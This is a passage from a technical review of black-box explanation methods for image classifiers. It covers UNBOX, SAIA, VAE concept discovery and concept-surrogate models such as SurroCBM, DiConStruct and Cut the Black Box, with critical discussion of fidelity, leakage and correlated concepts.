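4. It also calculates an intensity, $I_t = \max\{0,\ \tau - s_t\}$, which is the distance to a threshold $\tau$. A large distance calls for a strong change to the prompt and a small one for a slight change.
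5. Two lookup tables turn the trend and intensity into a short written instruction. One language-model agent uses it to suggest an edit, and another rewrites the prompt in at most 20 words.

The agent that suggests edits also sees the last ten prompts with its own comments on them, which helps it avoid going in circles.

UNBOX also keeps a store of successful words. Whenever the probability reaches a second threshold, UNBOX saves the prompt and splits it into words, dropping those like "the" and "with". It then generates and scores a picture for each remaining word. The store holds the five highest-scoring words. Carnemolla and colleagues give the example of a "dog sled" class that responds to huskies, snow, sleds and winter clothing. The store can keep all of these, even if a single prompt includes only one.

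The search ends when the classifier predicts the target class for ten pictures in a row, or after 1,000 steps. The result is the ranked list of stored words. A step takes about 15 seconds on two H100 processors, so the longest searches take just over four hours. Explaining all 200 CUB species could take up to 35 days.

### An invented run for the lazuli bunting

The run below is invented. It sets both thresholds to 0.01, as in the ImageNet experiments, and $\alpha$ to 0.5. A real search would probably need many more steps to get from a random object to a bird.

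| Step | Prompt | Probability | Earlier average | Trend | Intensity | Instruction to the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A picture of a random object | 0.0004 | – | – | 0.0096 | Make small changes to see what helps |
| 1 | A small bird on a branch | 0.0060 | 0.0004 | +0.0056 | 0.0040 | Right track, but change more |
| 2 | A small brown bird on a branch | 0.0020 | 0.0032 | −0.0012 | 0.0080 | Worse, so try another subject or setting |
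| 3 | A small blue bird with an orange breast on a branch | 0.3100 | 0.0026 | +0.3074 | 0 | Continue with slight changes |

Only the prompt in step 3 passes the store's threshold, so UNBOX tests its words separately. Suppose "bird" scores 0.006, "blue" 0.002 and "branch" 0.001, while "small", "breast" and "orange" score almost nothing ("orange" alone produces a picture of the fruit). A list of single words ranked by these scores would lose the combination that made the prompt succeed, which was a blue bird with an orange breast.

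The ranking is also fragile because each word's score comes from one generated picture. "Branch" might score well only because the generator happened to put a bird on the branch.

### Tests on ImageNet

Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on 30 ImageNet classes, half of them chosen because earlier work had found spurious features in them. The classifiers were ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They compared UNBOX with DEXTER, which needs the classifier's weights, and with CLIP-Dissect and WWW, which use the weights and a set of images to attach words to individual neurons.

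The table shows how well each method's words matched the class name, keywords from captions of 100 training pictures per class, and validation pictures of the class. In each pair, the first number is for ResNet-50 and the second for ViT-B/16.

| Method | Class name | Training keywords | Validation pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| WWW | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.73 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
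| DEXTER | 0.47 / 0.34 | 0.49 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.36 |
| UNBOX | 0.64 / 0.49 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.43 |
| Random words | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 |

UNBOX beat DEXTER in every comparison despite having less access, and it had the best results on ViT-B/16 for class names and keywords. WWW's descriptions matched the validation pictures better on both networks. CLIP-Dissect and WWW may have been at a disadvantage because they describe neurons, so Carnemolla and colleagues had to build each class description from the words for four neurons in the second-to-last layer and one output unit.

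Carnemolla and colleagues describe the scores as similarities, but random words score 0.03, or about one in thirty. This suggests the scores are the share of correct matches among the 30 classes. If so, UNBOX's lead over WWW on ResNet-50 class names, 0.64 to 0.60, is a difference of about one class. The standard deviation across UNBOX's three runs was 0.09, or nearly three classes.

An experiment on ten classes tested how much the store and the intensity signal contribute to UNBOX. Without either, the three scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.42. Adding the intensity signal doubled the keyword score to 0.60 but barely changed the others. Adding the store as well raised all three, to 0.90, 0.90 and 0.87. These final scores are far above the results for 30 classes, so the ten classes were probably easier than average.

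None of the three scores measures how much the classifier relies on a word. The class name itself would score highest on the class-name test, but users already know it if the service labels its outputs. Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, arguing that a low score may reveal a real bias in the classifier, since an accurate description of a biased classifier will differ from the class name.

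The UNBOX examples support this. Pictures of people typing raised ViT-B/16's score for "space bar" even when the key wasn't visible. ResNet-50's score for "snorkel" often rose with water, waves or sea animals. These may be UNBOX's most useful findings, but they would count as errors under the class-name test. Carnemolla and colleagues supported them with Grad-CAM maps, which require full access to the classifier.

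The UNBOX paper also lists human validation among its contributions but reports no study with human participants, so it gives no evidence that people understand a classifier better after reading UNBOX's words.

### What "water" means on Waterbirds

For Waterbirds, Carnemolla and colleagues instead started from "a picture of a bird" and raised both thresholds from 0.01 to 0.9. They used LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, to write five descriptions of each generated picture that scored highly, then ranked the descriptions by frequency. "Branch" emerged for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds, which fits the known link between bird and background in the training pictures.

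They tested the descriptions by using them to retrain the classifier. They used CLIP to compare each training picture with the descriptions for both classes, and put pictures that looked more like the opposite class in a separate group. They then trained a new classifier with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which focuses on the worst-performing group. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of classifiers trained in other ways. B2T finds its groups using keywords from captions of misclassified pictures.

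| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6 | 97.3 | 47.7 | 94.9 |
| DRO with the true groups | 89.9 | 91.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| DRO with B2T's groups | 90.7 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 93.2 |
| DEXTER | 90.5 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| UNBOX | 88.6 | 91.0 | 90.0 | 90.9 |

UNBOX's descriptions were good enough to sort the training pictures into useful groups. Finding the descriptions requires only class probabilities, but retraining requires the training pictures and their labels. The accuracies are for the retrained classifiers, so they don't measure how much the original classifier relied on water.

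The classifier's accuracy after ordinary training is better evidence that it relies on the background. Accuracy is 97.3 per cent on average but 62.6 per cent in the worst group, which shows that the classifier struggles with some combinations of bird and background. UNBOX's words are consistent with this, but they could have appeared even if the classifier ignored the background, because a text-to-image model asked for a duck will often draw it on a pond, and LLaVA will then mention water. Similarly, the model will often draw a songbird on a branch, and LLaVA will mention the branch.

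One way to check would be to run the generator without feedback from the classifier and count how often LLaVA mentions water in pictures of ducks and gulls. Another would be to generate the same duck on water and on grass and compare the waterbird–landbird margin. It would also help to know how well retraining works with words a person guessed from the class names. Carnemolla and colleagues report none of these.

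### What a high-scoring picture can show

A high score shows that the classifier responds to something in the picture, but not which words in the prompt mattered, because the generator adds details that the prompt doesn't mention. A word's score therefore depends on both the classifier and what the generator tends to add.

The generator also limits what the search can find. If it can't draw the stripe above a particular warbler's eye, no prompt will show whether the classifier uses that stripe. Features without a common name are also hard to find. Carnemolla and colleagues report that UNBOX struggled with "howler monkey", where the evidence seems to lie in dense foliage and subtle textures. Small changes to the prompt's wording barely affected the score, so the score did little to guide the search.

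Sometimes the best prompt is the name of the class. "Lazuli bunting" might produce an excellent picture of the bird and a probability near 1, but we wouldn't know whether the classifier responded to the blue head, the orange breast or the beak. To find out, someone would have to change these features one at a time.

Even when a word names a real visual property, a high score shows only that the property can be enough to activate the class in a generated picture. The property may have played no part in the classifier's decision about a particular photograph. Suppose a classifier predicts "waterbird" whenever it sees either water or a duck's bill. UNBOX might correctly report that water is enough, but the prediction for a photograph of a duck on grass would depend on the bill. For a duck on a lake, removing the water wouldn't change the prediction, because the bill would still be visible. Removing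 a concept from a photograph tests whether it was necessary for that prediction, which the score doesn't measure.

In *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) teach a diffusion model one text code for a picture's context and another for the features the classifier associates with each class. They then redraw a given photograph using the code for a different class. This requires only images and the classifier's predictions. The differences between the two pictures suggest what would have changed the decision, although a person still has to name them.

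A word that activates one class may also activate a similar class. When the classifier gives the target a probability of 0.99, the target's log-probability exceeds every rival's by at least $\ln(0.99/0.01) \approx 4.6$, so the classifier strongly favours the target for the picture as a whole. But UNBOX's threshold for storing a prompt on ImageNet was only 0.01. The classifier could give a picture of a blue bird a probability of 0.90 for indigo bunting and 0.02 for lazuli bunting, and the words in the picture's prompt would still become candidates for the lazuli bunting's list.

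The search could instead maximise the margin between the target $a$ and a chosen rival $b$:

$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_{t}\ \ln\frac{p_a(G(t))}{p_b(G(t))} \quad \text{with} \quad p_a(G(t)) \ge 0.5$$

Carnemolla and colleagues don't do this, but doing so would require no additional access. The lower limit on $p_a$ matters because the classifier might assign a picture of a teapot a probability of $10^{-6}$ for lazuli bunting and $10^{-9}$ for indigo bunting, which is a large margin even though the picture contains no bird.

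### Comparing pictures with and without an attribute

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) addresses some of these problems by keeping the object in every picture. Its system, SAIA, uses a language model to propose an attribute the classifier might rely on and to test it on generated and edited pictures. Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, such as "birds on beaches", it generates one set of pictures of birds on beaches and another of birds elsewhere. If the classifier's average scores for the two sets are too close, SAIA revises the conclusion and tries again, up to ten times.

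Because both sets contain birds, SAIA can't succeed just by naming the class. The sets may still differ in more than background, since the generator may put gulls on beaches and songbirds in forests. SAIA can also edit the background of a single picture, which gives better control.

To test SAIA against known answers, Li and colleagues built 130 artificial classifiers. Each combined an object detector with a second model that checked for an attribute and reduced the score if the attribute was missing. One recognised birds but gave lower scores to those without a beach background. Li and colleagues used a language model to judge whether SAIA or a competing method had come closer to the true description. When the classifiers relied strongly on the attribute, SAIA won about 60 per cent of comparisons with each of three competitors.

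SAIA did worse when either of two attributes was enough for a high score. It found both in one of five such classifiers, compared with four of five when the classifier required both. One classifier gave high scores to benches that were wooden or on a beach, but SAIA's answer was traditional park benches in natural settings. Li and colleagues think it probably stopped searching once it had found one attribute.

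The language model's priors also limit the search. SAIA did worse on classifiers with unusual biases, such as one that recognised aprons better when men wore them. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) also depends on a model's priors, because it uses a vision-language model to draw up its hierarchy of candidate attributes.

SAIA can run on class scores alone, but one of its tools finds the highest-scoring images in ImageNet, which requires running the classifier on the whole dataset.

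### Learning concepts that switch on and off

UNBOX and SAIA can only find concepts that a language model can put into words. *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (Tran, Akimoto and colleagues, 2021) trains a generator to discover concepts without words. Its explanations have the form "this is class Y because it has A and B and does not have C".

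The generator is a variational autoencoder. An encoder compresses a picture into a short code, and a decoder reconstructs the picture from it. Tran and colleagues give each concept a switch $\gamma_i$, which is 0 or 1, and a value $\alpha_i$ that describes its appearance. The decoder receives their product:

$$\psi_i = \gamma_i\,\alpha_i$$

It also receives a set of values $\beta$ for properties such as slant that shouldn't affect the class. For a letter, $\gamma_i$ might control whether a bottom stroke is present and $\alpha_i$ its length. If $\alpha_i$ were close to zero, $\psi_i$ would be nearly the same whether $\gamma_i$ was on or off, so Tran and colleagues keep $\alpha_i$ at 0.5 or above.

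Training rewards accurate reconstructions and switches that affect the classifier's answer. The effect of the switches is measured by mutual information,

$$I(\gamma;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid\gamma),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a single switch is on in half the pictures and completely determines which of two classes the classifier predicts, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the switch has no effect on the prediction, it is zero.

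A switch could score well by turning an E into a completely different letter, which would explain very little. Tran and colleagues therefore penalise switches that change many pixels. They also require that switching a concept on can only brighten pixels and switching it off can only darken them. Without these rules, one switch turned the digits 4, 7 and 9 into a 1.

On the letters A to F, the method found three concepts: a bottom stroke, a middle stroke and a right stroke. It explained an E as having a bottom stroke (otherwise it would be an F), having a middle stroke (otherwise a C) and lacking a right stroke (otherwise a B). Unlike UNBOX's word lists, each part of the explanation includes a rival class. However, these explanations cover only changes of label, so they miss smaller effects. The method also runs the classifier on the decoder's reconstruction, which may lack details of the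 original.

Training the generator needs gradients through the classifier, even though the title calls the classifier a black box. Training the mask explainer of Stalder and colleagues needs them too. Tran and colleagues don't mention this requirement, but they train with Adam, a gradient-based optimiser. They also build on *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020), which assumes that the classifier provides gradients with respect to its input. Once the generator is trained, anyone with access to the classifier's labels can flip the switches and observe the result.

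Tran and colleagues give zebra stripes as an example of a concept, but they tested the method only on small greyscale pictures of letters, digits and clothes. Their rule about brightening pixels would make stripes hard to generate, because turning a brown horse into a zebra means lightening some parts of its coat and darkening others. The method would need a different rule for animal photographs.

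The concepts can also change from one training run to the next. Tran and colleagues found that their two rules made the concepts more consistent, but they measured this using only the four runs, out of ten, that had the largest effect on the classifier. They warn that users might keep retraining the generator until it produces concepts they like.

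## Training an interpretable concept model to copy the classifier

UNBOX, SAIA and the generator of Tran and colleagues all create new pictures to learn what a classifier responds to. An explainer can also use ordinary photographs to train a surrogate, a simpler model that reproduces the classifier's answers. For each photograph, the explainer collects the classifier's answer and a set of concept scores, such as 0.9 for "blue head" and 0.1 for "hooked beak". It then trains the surrogate to predict the answers from the concept scores alone, and the surrogate's weights or rules serve as the explanation. LIME also fits a surrogate, but it uses the regions of one picture, while a concept surrogate can cover a whole dataset.

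Let $s(x)$ be the concept scores of picture $x$, $f(x)$ the classifier's answer, and $\mathcal{G}$ a family of readable models, such as linear functions or small decision trees. The explainer looks for

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, g(s(x_i))\big) + \lambda\,\Omega(g).$$

The loss $\ell$ measures disagreement with the classifier, $\Omega$ measures the surrogate's complexity, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the complexity term. The objective doesn't use the true labels. People can supply the concept scores by labelling pictures, or a model such as CLIP can produce them by comparing each picture with the concept's name. Either way, the only thing the explainer needs from the classifier is its outputs.

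### Fidelity and accuracy

A surrogate's fidelity is how often it agrees with the classifier, and its accuracy is how often it agrees with the true labels. If the classifier mistakes an indigo bunting for a lazuli bunting, a good surrogate makes the same mistake. Many papers report only accuracy, but fidelity can be bounded from the accuracies of the two models. If the classifier has accuracy $A_f$ and the surrogate has accuracy $A_g$, they must give different labels to at least a fraction $|A_f - A_g|$ of the pictures.

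High average fidelity can hide the failures that matter most when explaining why the classifier chose one class over another. CUB has about 29 test pictures per species, so two species make up about 1 per cent of the test set. A surrogate that cannot tell lazuli from indigo buntings might still agree with the classifier on 99 per cent of the pictures. To explain a choice between these two buntings, we'd want to measure how well the surrogate reproduces the classifier's margin between them on pictures of those species.

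*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes surrogates that must agree with a model on a finite set of examples from those that must agree on every possible input, and puts most surrogates in the first group. For photographs, complete agreement is rarely possible, because a concept surrogate gives the same answer to any two pictures with the same concept scores, even if the classifier classifies them differently.

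### Lazuli bunting or indigo bunting

Suppose a classifier has to choose between a lazuli bunting and an indigo bunting, whose male is blue all over. A linear surrogate computes a logit for each species by multiplying each concept score by that species' weight for the concept and adding up the results. The weights below are invented.

| Concept | Score in the photograph | Weight for lazuli | Weight for indigo | Difference | Contribution to the margin |
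|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue head | 0.9 | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| Orange breast | 0.8 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2.40 |
| White wing bars | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The logits are 5.7 for lazuli and 3.0 for indigo, so the margin is 2.7 and the odds are about 15 to 1 in favour of lazuli. The blue head has the largest lazuli weight and adds 3.6 of the 5.7 points. But it adds slightly more than that to the logit for indigo, the wrong species, so it reduces the margin. The orange breast increases the margin most.

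An outsider can compute margins from the probabilities but not logits, so they can't determine the weights for a single species. The two species' blue-head weights could be 4 and 4.5 or 14 and 14.5, since only the difference of −0.5 is fixed. A penalty on large weights would select one pair, but for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

### Post-hoc concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts from an image, then predicts the class from those concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) requires training a new network with concept labels. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) instead converts an existing network, and can take the concepts from another dataset or from written descriptions.

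Researchers use the name "post-hoc concept bottleneck" for two different methods. The original derives concepts from the network's embedding, the list of numbers it computes before the final decision, and aims to build an accurate replacement for the network. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also works from the embedding and trains its final linear layer on images with true labels. Neither method explains the original classifier's answers from its outputs alone.

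The surrogates that did worse than Hide and Seek in the tests by Tokas and colleagues are also concept bottlenecks, but they are trained to copy the classifier's predictions. If a separate model such as SigLIP provides the concept scores, this training requires access only to the classifier's outputs.

### Learning the concepts while copying

*SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains a variational autoencoder, as Tran and colleagues do, and uses the numbers in its latent code as the concepts, so it doesn't need a list of them. One set of concepts serves several classifiers. A mask of ones and zeros selects the concepts for each classifier's explanation, and a small decision tree predicts that classifier's answer from them.

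The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{identifiability}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{explainability}}$$

The identifiability term rewards accurate reconstruction of the pictures, so that the concepts cover the main variations among them. The fidelity term penalises disagreement with the classifiers. The explainability term favours statistically independent concepts, masks with few ones and simple trees.

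Pan and colleagues tested SurroCBM on pictures of three handwritten digits, each a 0, 1 or 5. They trained it on four classifiers at once. After the first round of training, they sampled new combinations of concept values, used the decoder to generate the corresponding pictures, and continued training on those.

| Classifier's task | Concepts used | Tree nodes | Accuracy before generated pictures (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
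|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the first digit | 1 | 2 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| Decide if the number is odd or even | 1 | 2 | 93.9 | 95.3 |
| Decide if the last two digits match | 2 | 8 | 88.2 | 94.5 |
| Add up the digits | 3 | 27 | 51.6 | 73.2 |

Pan and colleagues treat these figures as evidence of fidelity but call them accuracy, and don't make clear whether they compared the surrogate with the classifiers or with the true labels. But the concepts were sensible. Changing one concept turned the third digit from 0 to 5 to 1, and the mask assigned the right digits to the task of matching the last two. Pan and colleagues also reused the same concepts for two new classifiers, training only new masks and trees, and reported accuracies of 92.0 and 67.0 per cent.

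Training on existing pictures requires only the classifiers' outputs. Training on generated pictures may require more, because Pan and colleagues also update the decoder that produces them. If they treat each generated picture as fixed when comparing outputs, the outputs are enough, but if they use the fidelity loss to update the decoder, they need gradients through the classifiers. They don't specify which they do.

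A person still has to name each concept by changing its value and watching how the picture changes. This is easy with digits, but SurroCBM has no published test on birds or other animals. It used six numbers as its concepts in this experiment, and six numbers couldn't capture much of a bird photograph.

### Adding causal links between concepts

DiConStruct starts from named concepts and adds a graph of arrows between them. Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *DiConStruct*, use three inputs: the picture or a set of features taken from it, the classifier's score for a single class, and a graph that shows which concepts influence each other and the score. Training also requires concept labels. In the version with fixed, "global" weights, the estimated score is

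$$\operatorname{logit}(\hat{y}) = b + \sum_{k} w_k \operatorname{logit}(\hat{c}_k), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $\hat{c}_k$ is the predicted probability of concept $k$ and the sum covers the concepts with an arrow to the score. A similar formula predicts each concept from the concepts that point to it, plus a variable of its own that the network estimates from the picture. The loss is

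$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concepts}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{independence}}.$$

The surrogate's training loss penalises errors in predicting the classifier's score, errors in predicting the concepts and, in some versions, statistical dependence between the concepts' variables. To obtain an attribution, the user sets one concept to present or absent in the surrogate and recalculates the score.

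Training the copy requires access only to the classifier's outputs. Moreira and colleagues also copied a fraud detector built from decision trees, which has no gradients. In their bird experiment, however, the surrogate had an advantage because it received 512 features from a ResNet-34, the same kind of network they used to build the classifier.

The bird task was to decide whether a CUB picture shows a warbler. With only two classes, the weights are discriminative, but they only separate warblers from all other birds combined. They can't show why a classifier chose one warbler species over another.

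Moreira and colleagues measured fidelity as 100 per cent minus the average absolute error in the score. The table also includes a surrogate that always outputs zero. Warblers make up 12.6 per cent of the pictures, so if the classifier's average score is close to that, this useless surrogate would have a fidelity of about 87 per cent.

| Surrogate | Fidelity on CUB warblers (%) |
|---|---|
| Always answers zero (calculated) | about 87 |
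| Concept bottleneck trained on the classifier's scores | 93.9 |
| DiConStruct, global weights | 94.3 |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 96.3 |
| DiConStruct, local weights | 98.8 |

The local version's 98.8 per cent is the highest result but the least informative. This version calculates new weights for every picture, partly from the classifier's score, which is what it is supposed to predict. This explains how it can beat a network that is free to ignore concepts. The 94.3 per cent for global weights is a better measure of how much the concepts explain, and it is barely higher than the concept bottleneck's 93.9 per cent.

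The concepts are also crude. For each attribute, Moreira and colleagues recorded only whether a bird had the most common value, so the surrogate would treat two rare belly colours as the same. It predicted the concepts correctly about 75 per cent of the time.

### Copies that use the classifier's internal features

Some surrogate methods that appear to need only the classifier's outputs also use its internals to find the concepts or to check the copy. The table compares what each method needs.

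| Method | Source of concept scores | What training must match | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate tested by Tokas and colleagues | Separate vision model | Classifier's predictions | Outputs |
| SurroCBM | Encoder trained without concept labels | Several classifiers' answers | Outputs, possibly gradients |
| DiConStruct | Predictor trained on concept labels | Classifier's score for one class | Outputs |
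| Original post-hoc concept bottleneck | Classifier's embedding | True class labels | Internal features |
| Mixture of interpretable experts | Classifier's embedding | Classifier's predictions | Internal features and weights |
| Cut the Black Box | CLIP | Classifier's scores and internal features | Internal features |

Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, argue that one readable model is too simple to explain every picture. They train a series of experts, each of which explains the pictures it can handle with logical rules about concepts. A selector sends the other pictures on to a residual network, and the next expert tries to explain part of that. If $\pi^k$ is the selector's probability of choosing expert $g^k$, and $f^{k-1}$ is the network left over from the previous round, the loss for a picture with concepts $c$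 is

$$\ell\big(f^{k-1}(x),\, g^k(c)\big)\;\pi^k(c)\prod_{i=1}^{k-1}\big(1-\pi^i(c)\big).$$

The last two factors give the probability that the picture passes all the earlier experts and stops at this one. One expert's rules for the bay-breasted warbler include grey legs, and another's include a solid belly pattern. A single model, by contrast, gave the same rule for every bay-breasted warbler.

The classifiers were a ResNet-101 and a vision transformer (ViT). Ghosh and colleagues report accuracy rather than fidelity:

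| Model | CUB, ResNet-101 | CUB, ViT | AWA2, ResNet-101 | AWA2, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| The same with a residual | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Experts, on the pictures they cover | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Experts with the final residual | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The concept bottleneck's predictions must differ from the ResNet-101's on at least 12 per cent of the CUB pictures. The experts come closer to the original's accuracy, but they cover only 90 to 95 per cent of the pictures, and the residual handles the rest, which are the hardest.

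In 2024, Atienza, Bresson and colleagues, in *Cutting the Black Box*, took on the worry that a surrogate might copy the answers for different reasons. Their method, Cut the Black Box, scores each picture's concepts with CLIP and combines them using a Choquet integral:

$$\sum_i a_i u_i + \sum_{i<j} b_{ij}\min(u_i,u_j) + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\max(u_i,u_j)$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of concept $i$. The minimum raises the class score when two concepts appear together, and the maximum raises it when either one appears. None of the weights are negative, so a concept can't count directly against a class. An extra loss term trains the surrogate so that its intermediate values and the classifier's second-to-last layer can each be predicted from the other.

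This term doesn't guarantee that the surrogate and the classifier make their predictions for the same reasons. If orange breasts and wing bars always occur together, their scores are equally predictive, so a surrogate that uses the wrong one can still satisfy the term.

Atienza and colleagues tested VGG, ResNet-18 and ViT classifiers on collections of small pictures. They planned to measure how often surrogate and classifier chose the same label, but their published tables contain only accuracy. For VGG, these figures still set a lower limit on disagreement:

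| Dataset | VGG accuracy | Surrogate accuracy | Minimum disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 33% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.91 | 0.40 | 51% |

Atienza and colleagues suggest that low accuracy doesn't seem to harm the relevance of the explanations. That's hard to accept for Fashion-MNIST, where the surrogate gives a different label from VGG for most pictures.

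The choice of concepts also matters greatly. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate for ResNet-18 reached 0.91 with concepts chosen for the ten classes, but only 0.37 with common English words. The chosen list excluded class names but still allowed "domestic cat breeds", which became the leading concept for "cat". With the common words, "cute" ranked very high for "cat" and also for "dog". Like the blue head of the two buntings, "cute" may help identify a pet without separating cats from dogs.

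### Correlated concepts

Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity could give the wrong explanation. Suppose every bunting in the pictures has either both an orange breast and wing bars or neither, so the two concepts always have equal scores. The surrogate in the bunting example gave them differences of 3 and 1.5. Differences of 4.5 and 0, or 0 and 4.5, would fit equally well. A penalty on the squares of the weights would divide the effect equally, at 2.25 each. We can't determine from the classifier's answers to these photographs which version is right.

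This is a practical problem because related animals share so many traits. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) explains that all pictures of a class have the same concept labels in AWA2 and in the usual 112-concept version of CUB. AWA2 therefore has at most 50 different concept lists, which provide at most 50 independent equations. A linear surrogate for one margin has 86 unknowns (85 weights and an intercept), so there are at least 36 independent ways to change them without changing any of the surrogate's outputs on these lists. If the explainer uses only zebra and horse pictures, there are two lists, and any attribute that differs between them can account for the whole margin.

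Concept scores predicted from the pictures vary within a class, which gives the surrogate more information. But the scores can also carry information unrelated to the named concept, a problem known as leakage. For example, a predictor of "orange breast" might give higher scores to birds in dry scrub, and the surrogate could then use habitat information labeled as breast color. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes work that found leakage when a model learned the concepts and the task together, even when the concepts were decorrelated. DiConStruct also trains both together, and Moreira and colleagues expect its structure to reduce leakage but haven't measured the effect.

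The problem varies by dataset and model. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), leakage on CUB clearly affected only two of the tested models, neither of which used CLIP. On CelebA, however, the CLIP-based models did not separate "goatee", "no beard" and "smiling" well.

Better performance doesn't show that a model has learned to tell correlated concepts apart. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) varied how often a picture's number matched its colour. Accuracy on both the concepts and the final task rose as the match became more reliable, because a model can work out the number from the colour.

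Researchers also disagree about whether CUB's 112 concepts are complete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls them complete by construction, because each species has its own concept profile. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) calls them incomplete, because pictures of a species share many other visual cues. Both can be right, since the concepts can identify every species and still omit cues a classifier uses. For a surrogate, only coverage of those cues matters, because it has to copy the classifier.

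Language models provide a more direct test of the objection. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared open and closed models on four text classification benchmarks and found that models with similar predictions could differ sharply in which parts of the input caused them. This shows that matching predictions are weak evidence that two models make them for the same reasons, though it doesn't measure how often the reasons differ with images.

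### Residuals, causal graphs and interventions

One reply is to add a residual term, so that the concepts don't have to account for everything:

$$f(x) \approx g(s(x)) + r(x)$$

The residual $r$ can use the whole picture, so the concept scores are less likely to absorb unrelated information. On CUB with ResNet-101, adding the residual raised the concept bottleneck's accuracy from 0.76 to 0.85, close to the original's 0.88, but the residual itself isn't interpretable. A large residual suggests that the concept list is missing something, but it doesn't show whether the orange breast or the wing bars are responsible.

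A causal graph could help if we knew the right one. Moreira and colleagues used three algorithms to find graphs from the data and compared them with a trivial graph, in which every concept points straight to the score. With global weights, the discovered graphs had fidelities of 92.8, 93.9 and 94.3 per cent, and the trivial graph had 93.8. These differences are too small to show which graph is right. It's also unclear what an arrow from wing colour to breast colour would mean, since repainting a wing in a photograph leaves the breast unchanged, and the colours occur together because both depend on the species.

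Interventions provide stronger evidence if they affect the classifier itself. When Ghosh and colleagues set the ten most important concepts to zero in the experts built from the CUB vision transformer, accuracy fell by 53 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for a post-hoc concept bottleneck. This shows that the experts depend on those concepts, but not that the original classifier does, because the pictures it received stayed the same. Replacing 20 predicted concepts with their true values raised the experts' accuracy from 91 to 96 per cent, above the original's 92, so they were no longer copying the classifier. Ghosh and colleagues also acknowledge that their concepts may not reflect causal effects.

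We can test the classifier by editing the photograph and comparing the measured change in the margin with the surrogate's prediction. If we repaint the lazuli bunting's breast so that its concept score falls from 0.8 to 0, the surrogate with a difference of 3 predicts that the margin will drop by 2.4. The version with 4.5 predicts a drop of 3.6, and the one with 0 predicts no change. Two queries can rule out at least two of these versions if the edit changes only the breast. The explainer can then add the edited pictures to the training set, where they break the correlation. SurroCBM does something similar by generating digits that combine concept values in new ways.

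A linear surrogate can suggest concepts for all 1,225 pairs of AWA2 classes without further queries, so the explainer can reserve edits for the pair of interest. The edits should also cover concepts that correlate strongly with the leading ones, even those with zero weight, because the surrogate may have assigned weight to the wrong concept.

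## Concept extractors tested on VGG networks with animal and bird images

MACE and PACE are the best-known concept extractors that researchers have tested on images of animals and birds. Both need the classifier's feature maps, although both papers call the classifier a black box. In *Explainable Image Classification*, Kamakshi and Krishnan (2023) define a black box simply as the model whose working needs to be explained. They also worked on MACE and PACE, so they probably used the term the same way there.

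Their survey describes a network that classifies birds as albatrosses, hummingbirds or pelicans. If it misclassifies an albatross as a pelican, a good explanation might be that this albatross has a beak like a pelican's. If it identifies pelicans by the water behind them, an explanation should reveal that too. MACE and PACE both search for such parts and backgrounds without a predefined list of names.

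### How MACE builds its concepts

Kumar and colleagues were dissatisfied with saliency maps that highlight the whole animal and look almost the same for the predicted class and the runner-up. They wanted several smaller regions for each class, each scored by how much it matters. Their method, MACE, attaches to a trained network between the last convolutional layer and the first dense layer. It has four parts, which train together while the classifier stays fixed.

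The first part makes concept maps. If $x_d$ is the classifier's feature map number $d$, the map for concept $j$ of class $k$ is

$$c_{jk} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{d}\theta_{jkd}\,x_d\Big).$$

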